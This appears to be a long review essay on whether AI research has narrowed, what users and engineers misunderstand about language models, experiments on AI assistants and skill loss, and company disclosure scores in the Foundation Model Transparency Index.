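Suppose a research group is choosing between two projects that would each take six months. One would test whether an existing model can summarise medical records. The other would test a new way of dividing text into tokens, which requires training a model from the beginning. If a downloadable model then cuts the medical project to two weeks, the group can do 13 studies of that kind in the time one tokenizer study takes. The tokenizer study is no harder than before, but it now has to be 13 times as valuable as a medical study to be worth choosing. (The figures are invented.)

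Participants said that successful tools work like hidden funding for the projects that fit them. They also said that projects that don't fit can become harder in absolute terms, because reviewers now expect more. One participant recalled that reviewers once accepted that a university group's system would do worse than Google's, but now expect it to match. A new design has to compete from the start with systems that thousands of people have already improved.

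*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes Messeri and Crockett's argument that when an AI system becomes standard scientific equipment, users adopt the decisions built into it without learning what they were or why anyone made them. Anyone who downloads a language model likewise accepts its tokenizer and the mix of text it was trained on.

Other sciences provide some evidence that researchers cluster around questions that are easy to study. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that, in most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics is about 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI than among the rest. Papers that use other methods are about as varied as papers that use none, so using a method doesn't concentrate research on its own. But the comparison doesn't show that AI drew scientists away from other topics. Perhaps AI only works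 well on certain problems so far, and the people already studying those problems adopted it first.

If convenience has narrowed research on AI, methods should have converged more than topics have, because researchers can apply a general-purpose model to almost any topic. Most studies of research diversity measure topics, so they could miss this narrowing.

### Have the topics narrowed?

A field can be diverse because it has many topics, because papers are spread evenly among them, or because the topics are very different from one another. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used three measures that give these properties different weight. The first covers only how evenly papers are spread. The second, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each has. The third, Rao-Stirling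 diversity, combines size and distance:

diversity = Σ p(i) × p(j) × d(i,j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of papers on two different topics, d(i,j) is the distance between the topics, and the sum covers every pair in both orders. If half the papers are about translation and half are about grammar, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2, the diversity is 0.1. If the second topic is instead robotics, at a distance of 0.9 from translation, the diversity is 0.45.

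The researchers took the AI papers from a preprint archive up to August 2020 and identified their topics with a program that groups words that tend to occur together. By two measures, the diversity of topics rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. By Weitzman's measure, it grew and levelled off earlier.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) covers about 494,000 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021, sorted into 150 topics. It measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every topic is the same size and close to 1 if one topic takes up nearly everything. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose, so by this measure research was narrowing in the years when Klinger and colleagues found it widening. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different sets of papers. In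 the preprint archive, 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012, and some of the apparent widening may come from existing groups starting to post their work there. Despite this difference, the studies found that research was no longer widening by the late 2010s, several years before ChatGPT.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, covered 2015 to 2025 with a measure that doesn't need a list of topics. They picked random pairs of papers from the same year and discipline and compared the words in each pair, and separately the technical terms. If P and Q describe how often each term occurs in the two papers, and M is the average of P and Q, then

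distance = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

where H is entropy in bits. Two papers with no terms in common are at a distance of 1. If each uses two terms equally often and they share one, M gives the three terms shares of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the distance is √(1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5), or 0.71. Real papers share far less than half their terms, so the averages are close to 1.

The average distance between papers hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell in almost a straight line, by 0.0019 a year until 2022 and by 0.0011 a year since then when measured on technical terms. The total fall over the decade is less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so computer science papers have become only slightly more alike. The trend slowed a little after ChatGPT appeared.

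Part of the fall may be unrelated to topics. Papers in biology and medicine also seemed to converge, sharply after 2022, but no longer did once the team removed 105 stock phrases about things such as licences and authors' roles. The team didn't filter the computer science papers, which have also become more uniform in format. The share with the same five sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55%. Longer papers also tend to share more words, but length can't be the whole explanation, because mathematics papers lengthened faster than computer science papers up to 2022 without converging much.

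Counts of particular subjects show a larger change. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Keywords containing "language model" appeared in under 4% of papers in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2025. At ACL, papers labelled "large language models" went from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, while the number on neural machine translation stayed about the same. Since the conference almost tripled in size over those years, translation's share of papers fell considerably. Some of the change may be in labelling, since a researcher who would have labelled a translation paper "machine translation" in 2019 may now label it "large language models".

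Two other results suggest that topics have remained varied. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) sorted language-processing papers from an earlier and a later period into 70 topics. No topic disappeared, and in 39 of them, which cover 62% of the papers, neither period accounted for more than 60% of a topic's papers after adjusting for the size of each period. The topics that shrank included analyzing the grammar of sentences and distinguishing the meanings of a word, which were once central problems in the field and concern how language works more than how a product performs.

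Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, followed 13,388 preprints that were popular on Hugging Face between May 2023 and April 2026. They measured entropy,

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of topic i in a given month. It stayed at around 7.9 bits, as much variety as about 240 equally common topics would give, and new topics kept appearing. They conclude that AI research is broadening.

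This goes beyond their evidence. A language model wrote the topic labels freely, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" could count as two topics. When Du and colleagues merged such labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers. The monthly number of papers more than tripled at its peak, and a larger sample usually has higher entropy because it contains more rare labels. If the entropy stayed level despite this, the underlying variety may have fallen slightly. Users also chose the papers by voting, and papers with unusual combinations of topics got about twice as many votes as conventional ones, so the collection probably looks more varied than the field is.

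Studies limited to language-processing conferences can make a topic seem to be vanishing when it has only moved to other venues. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active researchers in the field published about 80% of their papers at ACL's venues until 2020 but only 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%.

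### Have the methods narrowed?

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) counted the model names in 7,650 papers from the main language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2023. The table compares the EMNLP conference at the start and end of that period.

| Share of all model mentions | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and models based on it | 55% | 25% |
| GPT and models based on it | 5% | 30% |
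| Recurrent networks | 20% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 6% | 1% |
| All others | 14% | 42% |

By one reading, choice has widened. The chance that two randomly chosen mentions came from the same family fell from about 35% in 2020 to less than 20% in 2023. The share of papers in which one family made up more than half of all mentions also fell, from around 80% to 70%.

Researchers named a wider range of models in 2023, but nearly all had the same basic design. BERT and GPT are both transformers, and so are T5 and Llama, the largest of the other families that year. The main alternatives to transformers were recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another, and convolutional networks, which look at a few neighbouring words at a time. Together they fell from 26% of mentions to 3%. Mentions are only a rough guide to use, but a fall this large is hard to explain by writing habits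 alone.

Something similar happens within a single topic. Among the popular reinforcement learning papers that Du and colleagues followed, the share mentioning the training method GRPO rose from almost none to about 65% in the year to early 2025. A count of topics would not show this change, because all of these papers were about reinforcement learning.

The evidence therefore fits the prediction that methods would converge more than topics. It also fits the simpler explanation that researchers adopted the transformer because it was better.

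### Other causes of narrowing

Computing costs could narrow research even if abstraction had no effect. If only a few companies can afford to train large models, everyone else has to study what those companies build, and one interviewee feared that the field was creating "an upper class of AI". Downloadable models reduce this problem, because without them most university researchers couldn't study large models at all. That is the right comparison, rather than a world in which every group trains its own model.

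Companies may also have narrowed research by hiring researchers and working with universities. Klinger and colleagues found that companies made up about 10% of the institutions taking part in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects. In random samples of 1,000 papers each, those involving companies were less diverse than the rest by every measure. The gap between individual organisations is less certain. When the team adjusted for how much each one published, companies differed clearly from other institutions in only 5 of 18 estimates. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Industry may have influenced these universities through joint work and funding, or they may have moved early into the area that was producing results.

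Several interviewees blamed peer review for narrowing research. Reviewers have usually built their careers on the current method, and one participant said that anyone who tries to break with it will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". As the field has grown, more reviewers have been junior researchers, who are under pressure to publish quickly themselves. Funders had pushed in the same direction long before. Participants remembered that DARPA, the American defence research agency, once paid for speculative work with no fixed targets but began to demand yearly scores in the early 2000s. Some thought this emphasis on immediate results had kept neural networks, now the dominant method, out of favour until about 2011.

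The remaining explanation is the success of the method itself. Many researchers left BERT within about three years for newer models that could do more, even though BERT had excellent free tools and years of published advice. That is evidence against the idea that software had locked them in. But Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that the shift was uneven. Between 2020 and 2023, BERT's share of mentions fell from 56% to 19% in the quarter of papers that discussed language models most, but stayed above 40% in the quarter that discussed them least. People who study the models switched quickly, while those who only needed a model as a component kept BERT. They may have done so out of convenience, or because it was good enough for their purpose.

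Timing also counts against closed models as the original cause. Computer science papers were already becoming more alike in 2015, three years before BERT and seven before ChatGPT. Shared frameworks are harder to rule out, since TensorFlow appeared in 2015, but people wrote the frameworks because deep learning had begun to work so well. Deep learning's success is probably the main cause of the convergence, and convenient software probably made it faster and more complete. No study has separated the two effects. A useful test would compare methods that did equally well in early trials but had different amounts of software support.

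### Cycles, and what people do with the time saved

Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought that narrowing is a normal phase. After an important paper, researchers apply the new method to every task they can find, which one participant called "land grab stuff". After a few years the easy results run out, such papers become hard to publish, and researchers study the method's flaws or look for a replacement. Several participants placed prompting in the first phase. They disagreed about whether making models larger also belonged there or was a way of exploring, since it had produced abilities nobody expected.

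The longer record gives this view some support. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the most prominent AI topic of the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. It lost its lead, and research spread out for two decades before concentrating again. Some interviewees thought the present cycle was different because the whole field now shares the same few models as well as the same ideas. The thirty years of data cover only one full cycle, which is too little to tell whether they are right.

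*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence how the tools develop. It advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, so that the ideas would be ready in advance and manufacturers would have a reason to build the hardware. Only people who understand the hardware well enough to design for it can do this.

Shared tools could help research widen again, because a student who saves five months of setup can spend them on a new question. The interviews suggest that some students do, but that much of the saved time goes into more papers of the same kind because of pressure to publish. In the past, the alternative to the dominant approach came from people who worked below the popular layer of abstraction, such as the neural-network researchers who wrote C++ while their colleagues used LISP. The field can produce such people again if enough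 students still learn to build a model themselves.

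## What users and developers know: surveys, tests and experiments

Researchers can measure understanding directly by asking people how a language model works or by testing what they expect it to do. Most research of this kind is on people who use chatbots to write code. They know more about computers than the general public, but few are among the language researchers in Liang's timeline.

### Links that the chatbot could not open

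O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken beliefs in real conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats between anonymous users and a free chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot's code is public, so the team knew that it only passed text to and from the model and could not open web pages, run programs, make images or remember earlier conversations.

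The team took 11,429 English conversations containing Python code and had language models flag prompts that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. They then read the flagged conversations. Of the 754 left after they removed duplicates and conversations filed under the wrong language, 450 contained at least one such prompt. In 221, the user expected the chatbot to read something on the internet. In 85, the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 asked it to run code, and in 62 wanted a picture, a plot or some other file. Other mistakes, such as expecting it to recall a previous chat, turned up in eight conversations or fewer.

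The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened. In a pilot sample of 500, the team had flagged 10%, using a longer list of mistakes and looser definitions. Neither figure measures the share of users who are mistaken, because a user's belief that a chatbot searches the web shows only when they paste in a link, and someone who pastes one may just be checking whether it works. The team therefore calls these misconceptions "potential".

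The chatbot often did little to correct the user. Only a quarter of the internet conversations contained a plain statement such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". One user gave the address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot couldn't see the file and wrote code that used columns called Month, Day and Hour, but the file had a single column for the date and time. The program failed, and the chatbot told the user to check the data. People can learn a good deal about a model by prompting it, but this user could easily have come away with a false belief.

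Most of these mistakes concern the product more than the model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter in 2023, at first for subscribers who switched it on and later by default. A ChatGPT user who had always believed that chatbots run code was then correct without having learned anything. If someone repeated the study on a current product with web search, they would probably count fewer misconceptions for the same reason.

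### Scientists who took ChatGPT for a search engine

The study's lead author had already found similar beliefs among scientists. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan who wrote code with the help of language models, 180 of whom had tried ChatGPT. The survey covered their habits, while questions about how the models work came up only in interviews with 14 of them.

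Three of the 14 compared ChatGPT to Google, one of whom said it "uses a ranking algorithm just like Google". Another thought it performed calculations like Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics by fixed rules. A fourth scientist saw no need to run generated code, because he or she thought ChatGPT could run Python or R itself. Some versions could already run Python, using the code interpreter. Fourteen volunteers from one university are too few to estimate how common these views are.

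Such beliefs could affect how carefully people check an answer. A scientist who thinks ChatGPT looks things up in the official documentation has little reason to open it. Four of the 14 judged generated code partly by asking the chatbot to explain it. This check is circular because the explanation comes from the same model as the code. Most were confident that they could catch errors, but one who had asked for a program that followed a published paper's steps accepted code that smoothed the data over a window twice as long as the paper specified. O'Brien doesn't show that wrong ideas about the model caused such oversights, but proposes testing whether they do.

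### Slogans that mislead experts

People who know much more than these scientists can also be wrong. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*) that researchers and policy-makers rely on slogans that each present one true fact about language models as the whole truth.

| The belief | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| They are just autocomplete | Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token | Later training and the tools in the product |
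| They give the average of the internet | A model learns probabilities from a huge body of text | Each answer is one choice among many, and settings affect the choice |
| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output is a new combination |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the weights | The current conversation and any separate store of notes |
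| Safety training is a removable filter | Products may also have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is different from having beliefs and wishes |

The phrase "just next-token prediction" accurately describes the goal of pre-training, but it can mislead because it doesn't describe the computations a trained model uses to reach that goal. In Claude's case, these include planning ahead. The phrase "average of the internet" is wrong for a simpler reason. No word is the average of "mat", "floor" and "sofa", so a model completing "The cat sat on the" picks one of them.

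Lin's article argues from examples and doesn't count how many experts hold each belief. Some of the examples are unconvincing. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", and Lin treats this as a case of the autocomplete misconception. But the warning is correct, and an editor who knows exactly how models work could have written it. Lin is more persuasive about slogans that people repeat without their original context. "Stochastic parrots", for example, began as shorthand for a broad criticism of large models, including their training data and social harms, but people now use it as a theory of what the models are.

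### A five-minute explanation

If wrong ideas about language models lead people to trust bad answers, explaining how the models work should help. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of computing. They randomly assigned each person to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three gave the same account of how models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools, and one as companions. Everyone then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

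People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine video neither raised nor lowered the ratings, but it did affect people's trust in the models' answers and their general feelings about the models. Nine months later, the team repeated the experiment with 604 people and found the same pattern. It also added a task in which participants looked up facts with a language model's help. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

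A short lesson in how the models work made people somewhat more careful, even though it didn't change their view of the models' minds. The lesson may have worked more by making people suspicious than by informing them, since an attentive reader can spot a contradiction without knowing anything about tokens. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues build on found that people are less sensitive to consistent but false answers.

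### Whether people once knew more

These studies show that some users misunderstand the models, but not that understanding has declined, because none of them tested comparable people on the same factual questions at two different times. Chen and colleagues came closest by repeating their ratings after nine months, but the ratings are more about minds than about how the models work, and they were repeated to check an experiment.

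Lin also cites nationally representative studies of the metaphors people use for AI, which found that the public sees it as increasingly human-like. This is a change over time, but a metaphor is a poor test of knowledge, since an engineer who calls Claude a colleague may still know how it works. Chatbots have also become better at conversation, so people may be responding to a change in the products.

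In 2018 most people had no opinion about how language models work, so the public had little knowledge to lose. Someone who now thinks ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database has gone from having no belief to having a wrong one. Misplaced trust in computers is also older than language models. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which people checking spreadsheets were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

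An old exam would be enough to test whether researchers, the group whose knowledge Liang was worried about, understand less than they used to. If a university tested its new doctoral students on tokenizers, attention and training in 2019, it could give this year's students the same exam and compare the scores.

### Learning a library with an AI assistant

Randomised experiments can test a proposed cause even when the trend is unknown. The best-known example is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin both worked with Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want their result.

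The experiment involved 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with it. Everyone could use the instructions and search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. All 52 then took a quiz on the library without AI help.

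Anthropic's summary gives the average scores as 50% for the group with the assistant and 67% for the group without. The difference is 17 percentage points, although some later accounts describe it as "17% lower", which would be a smaller gap. (The paper also puts it at 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) To compare such results across different tests, researchers divide the difference by the spread of the scores:

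d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation

Here d was 0.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who worked without the assistant would outscore a randomly chosen person who had it about 70% of the time. With only 52 people, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. People with it took about 23 minutes on average, and people without it took about 25. Everyone with it finished, though, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Some people with the assistant spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions.

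The largest gap was on questions about debugging. People working alone typically ran into three errors, while people with the assistant ran into one. Some of those errors, such as forgetting to wait for an operation to finish, involved ideas that the quiz tested, so programmers who fixed one themselves had learned one of the answers.

### Different ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the people who had the assistant into six groups.

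| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

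The last three groups contain half of these people and averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of the programmers who had no assistant. The other half averaged about 33%. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener or more able to begin with, so their scores don't show that an assistant does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. The keener half of the programmers without an assistant probably averaged more than 67%, so using one may have lowered scores even among people who asked for explanations.

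People who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, and they took longer. Working out what the code did was apparently the effort that mattered.

The conditions encouraged participants to delegate to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as quickly as possible and paid them a flat fee, and no participant needed Trio for their job. However, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code by themselves to reduce learning further, because such agents need even less from the programmer, but the experiment didn't include any.

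### Later results, for and against

Some later experiments found a smaller loss, and at least one found a gain. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with ChatGPT and 26 without it. On the third task, those without it took almost twice as long (11.4 minutes against 5.9). When asked immediately afterwards, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. In a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. This is weak evidence about understanding, because people remember little of what they didn't write, but the students without ChatGPT also did better on the retention quiz as a whole.

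The second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar result with fractions. It randomly assigned 667 adults to solve 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. Those who had used the AI did worse on the last three. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations across a set of trials that had 1,222 participants and appears to include this one. The loss was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

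*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in supervised sessions, some with AI and some without. Those who had used AI then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test of facts and concepts, and the gain persisted a week later. Fan puts the number of students at 211 and attributes the gain mainly to those who had asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

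Being able to ask questions may help someone studying a topic more than someone racing to finish a program, which could explain much of the difference from Shen and Tamkin's result. In both experiments, people who sought explanations learned more than those who sought finished work, but participants chose which to seek, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, but those who asked for help may already have been worse at logic puzzles.

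The best evidence that the form of help matters comes from a trial that Fan describes, because the researchers chose which help students got. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with no AI, with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, or with the same model set up to give hints instead of solutions. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

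Studies of programming courses show little average effect of AI on exam scores. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students. AI raised exam scores by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Three of the studies let students with AI keep using it in the exam, where it raised their scores by 0.76. In exams without AI, it lowered scores by an estimated 0.06, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.36 to a gain of 0.24.

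A loss of 0.2 or 0.3 would fit both this result and Shen and Tamkin's, so the two don't contradict each other. But this result suggests that the large loss Shen and Tamkin found in one hour is a poor predictor of the loss over a course lasting several weeks, in which students can recover and teachers can guide how they use the tools. Six of the ten studies didn't fully randomise their students, though, and all ten date from before 2026.

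Most of the evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI while practising tended to improve more slowly, but the same was not true of users who had appeared on the rosters of two major programming competitions. Strong competitors may use AI to practise better, or they may already have had other advantages.

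Fan concludes that no one can yet say whether AI is reducing skill in the population. The experiments, which measure what people can do alone, cover about a thousand people at most. The companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what anyone learned. Fan's reading is fair, although there is stronger evidence that an assistant that hands over finished answers can reduce what a person learns from a task.

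### From code to language models

Nearly all these experiments measure knowledge of something other than language models, such as fractions or the Python library Trio. Someone who learns Trio by hand knows no more about attention or pre-training than someone who had GPT-4o do the work. When a programmer uses an AI assistant, the language model is the abstraction layer, and the programmer may fail to learn the code beneath it. The model is itself beneath a layer, the API, when a researcher prompts GPT-4.

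The results support Liang's explanation only by analogy. They show that people can finish a task through a convenient layer and learn less about what is under it, but not that researchers who prompt a closed model would otherwise have learned to train one. Many might have worked on a different problem, or downloaded a model and learned nothing about how it works.

The connection to language models is direct in one respect, because the people who build them write code. A student who asks an agent to write the attention function, and submits it when the tests pass, may end up like the four programmers who had the assistant write everything. CS336 advises its students to switch off AI autocomplete. But a quiz on Trio can't measure how much a student would lose by ignoring that advice, because understanding why a training run fails takes mathematics and experience as well as the ability to read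 code.

### What engineers at AI companies report

Evidence from staff at AI laboratories is more directly relevant, because some of the coding they delegate to AI is for building language models. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, though more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, show that the team that pre-trains Claude used it mainly to build new features, which often meant running extra experiments.

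Some of the staff feared that their skills were fading. One said that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code that turns out not to matter, but gradually learn how the whole system works. Claude now goes straight to the fault, so they learn less this way. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now had to ask the AI. A senior engineer who had learned "the hard way" thought a beginner would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

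They also worried about supervising Claude, because an engineer needs coding skill to notice when it is wrong and may lose that skill by relying on it. One person recalled a proposal that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior, and that only someone with experience would have rejected. Shen and Tamkin's result fits this concern, because the people who had used their assistant were weakest at debugging.

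Others weren't troubled. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning, and another admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". Several compared the change to earlier abstractions. One was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data that modern languages handle automatically, but would rather think about what the code makes possible. A colleague said that most engineers had lost their deep understanding of memory when they moved to higher-level languages.

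Junior staff were also taking fewer questions to senior colleagues. One senior engineer found this sad but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Many of those questions would once have gone to someone like George, the telephone engineer with the binders. If Claude answers them well, the juniors lose little knowledge, but the senior staff may stop noticing what the juniors don't understand.

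Anthropic quotes these views without counting how many people held each one. The answers weren't anonymous, and employees were assessing their own company's product, so they had some reason to play down its drawbacks. The company interviewed the first 53 people to reply, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest. The employees were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, much weaker models than those they have now.

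A newer survey from Microsoft had more positive results. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 of the company's developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. In the answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work previously beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mainly building for AI agents and directing them. Some said they had learned new skills with AI's help. A question about new abilities is unlikely to prompt developers to mention lost ones, so the survey doesn't refute the fears at Anthropic.

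The Microsoft developers also described writing down what they had previously known only from experience, because an agent needs clear standards and background to work well. Sul and Ré similarly put their ideas about GPU programming into prompts. New employees can read such notes, and most experts used to leave less behind. But Choudhuri found that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so someone still has to know enough to recognize when an agent has followed the notes but produced something wrong.

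## What outsiders can find out and teach themselves

An engineer at Anthropic can ask the people who trained Claude how it works. Everyone else has to learn from what the companies publish and from studying or building other models.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough record of what companies publish. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, which includes Liang, has produced it three times since 2023. For each edition, the team picks major companies and scores each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each.

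*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has 34 indicators for what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 for the model and its release, and 36 for its use afterwards. One indicator covers how much data the company trained on, and another covers whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. A company could therefore score about 60 without revealing how it built its model.

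The team invites each company to write a report on all 100 indicators. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed, so the team wrote reports on six more from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by about ten points on average. The Index therefore partly measures how much work a company puts into answering.

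### Why the average fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by six points on average, from about 55 to 49. The 2024 average uses AI21 Labs' score of 75 from The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency*. The other 11 points of the 17-point fall came from replacing five companies that averaged about 63 with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged less than 22.

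The indicators also changed. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. The team made several stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports by the 2025 rules, so the effect of these changes on the scores is unknown.

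Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the other seven fell by only two points, from 56 to 54, because gains by IBM (31 points) and Writer (16), which sells language models to businesses, nearly cancelled out losses at the other five. Leaving out Mistral makes the industry look more open, though, since declining to write a report is a step towards secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% to 30%.

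Six companies appear in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six scores rose and then fell, and their average is still above its 2023 level. The rise may partly reflect a change in method, because the team searched for public information itself in 2023 and began asking companies for reports in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributes 14 of that year's 58 points to facts that companies first released during the process.

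Specific facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the compute supplier for GPT-4, but in 2025 it named no supplier for o3. AI21 Labs reported training one model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for its next model. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4.

### What companies keep secret

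Companies are most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. On average they earned 15% of the available points there, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 26% on computing power, and only IBM and Writer stated how much computing their final training run took. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with the tests it publishes scores on, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

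IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. At least 43 of Anthropic's 46 points therefore come from other topics, such as its rules for users and its testing for risks, so its fourth place overall is misleading for someone who wants to learn how companies build models.

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's entry for 27 indicators is the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argues that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that details of its data could help people poison that data by planting harmful text for the next model to learn from. Wan and colleagues also cite copyright lawsuits, which make it risky for a company to list its training data.

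They also point out that the three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may ask where a model's data came from before they buy. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything and stay in business. OpenAI might lose more by doing so, because the companies that probably use the most computing power are also the most secretive about it.

### Newer evidence

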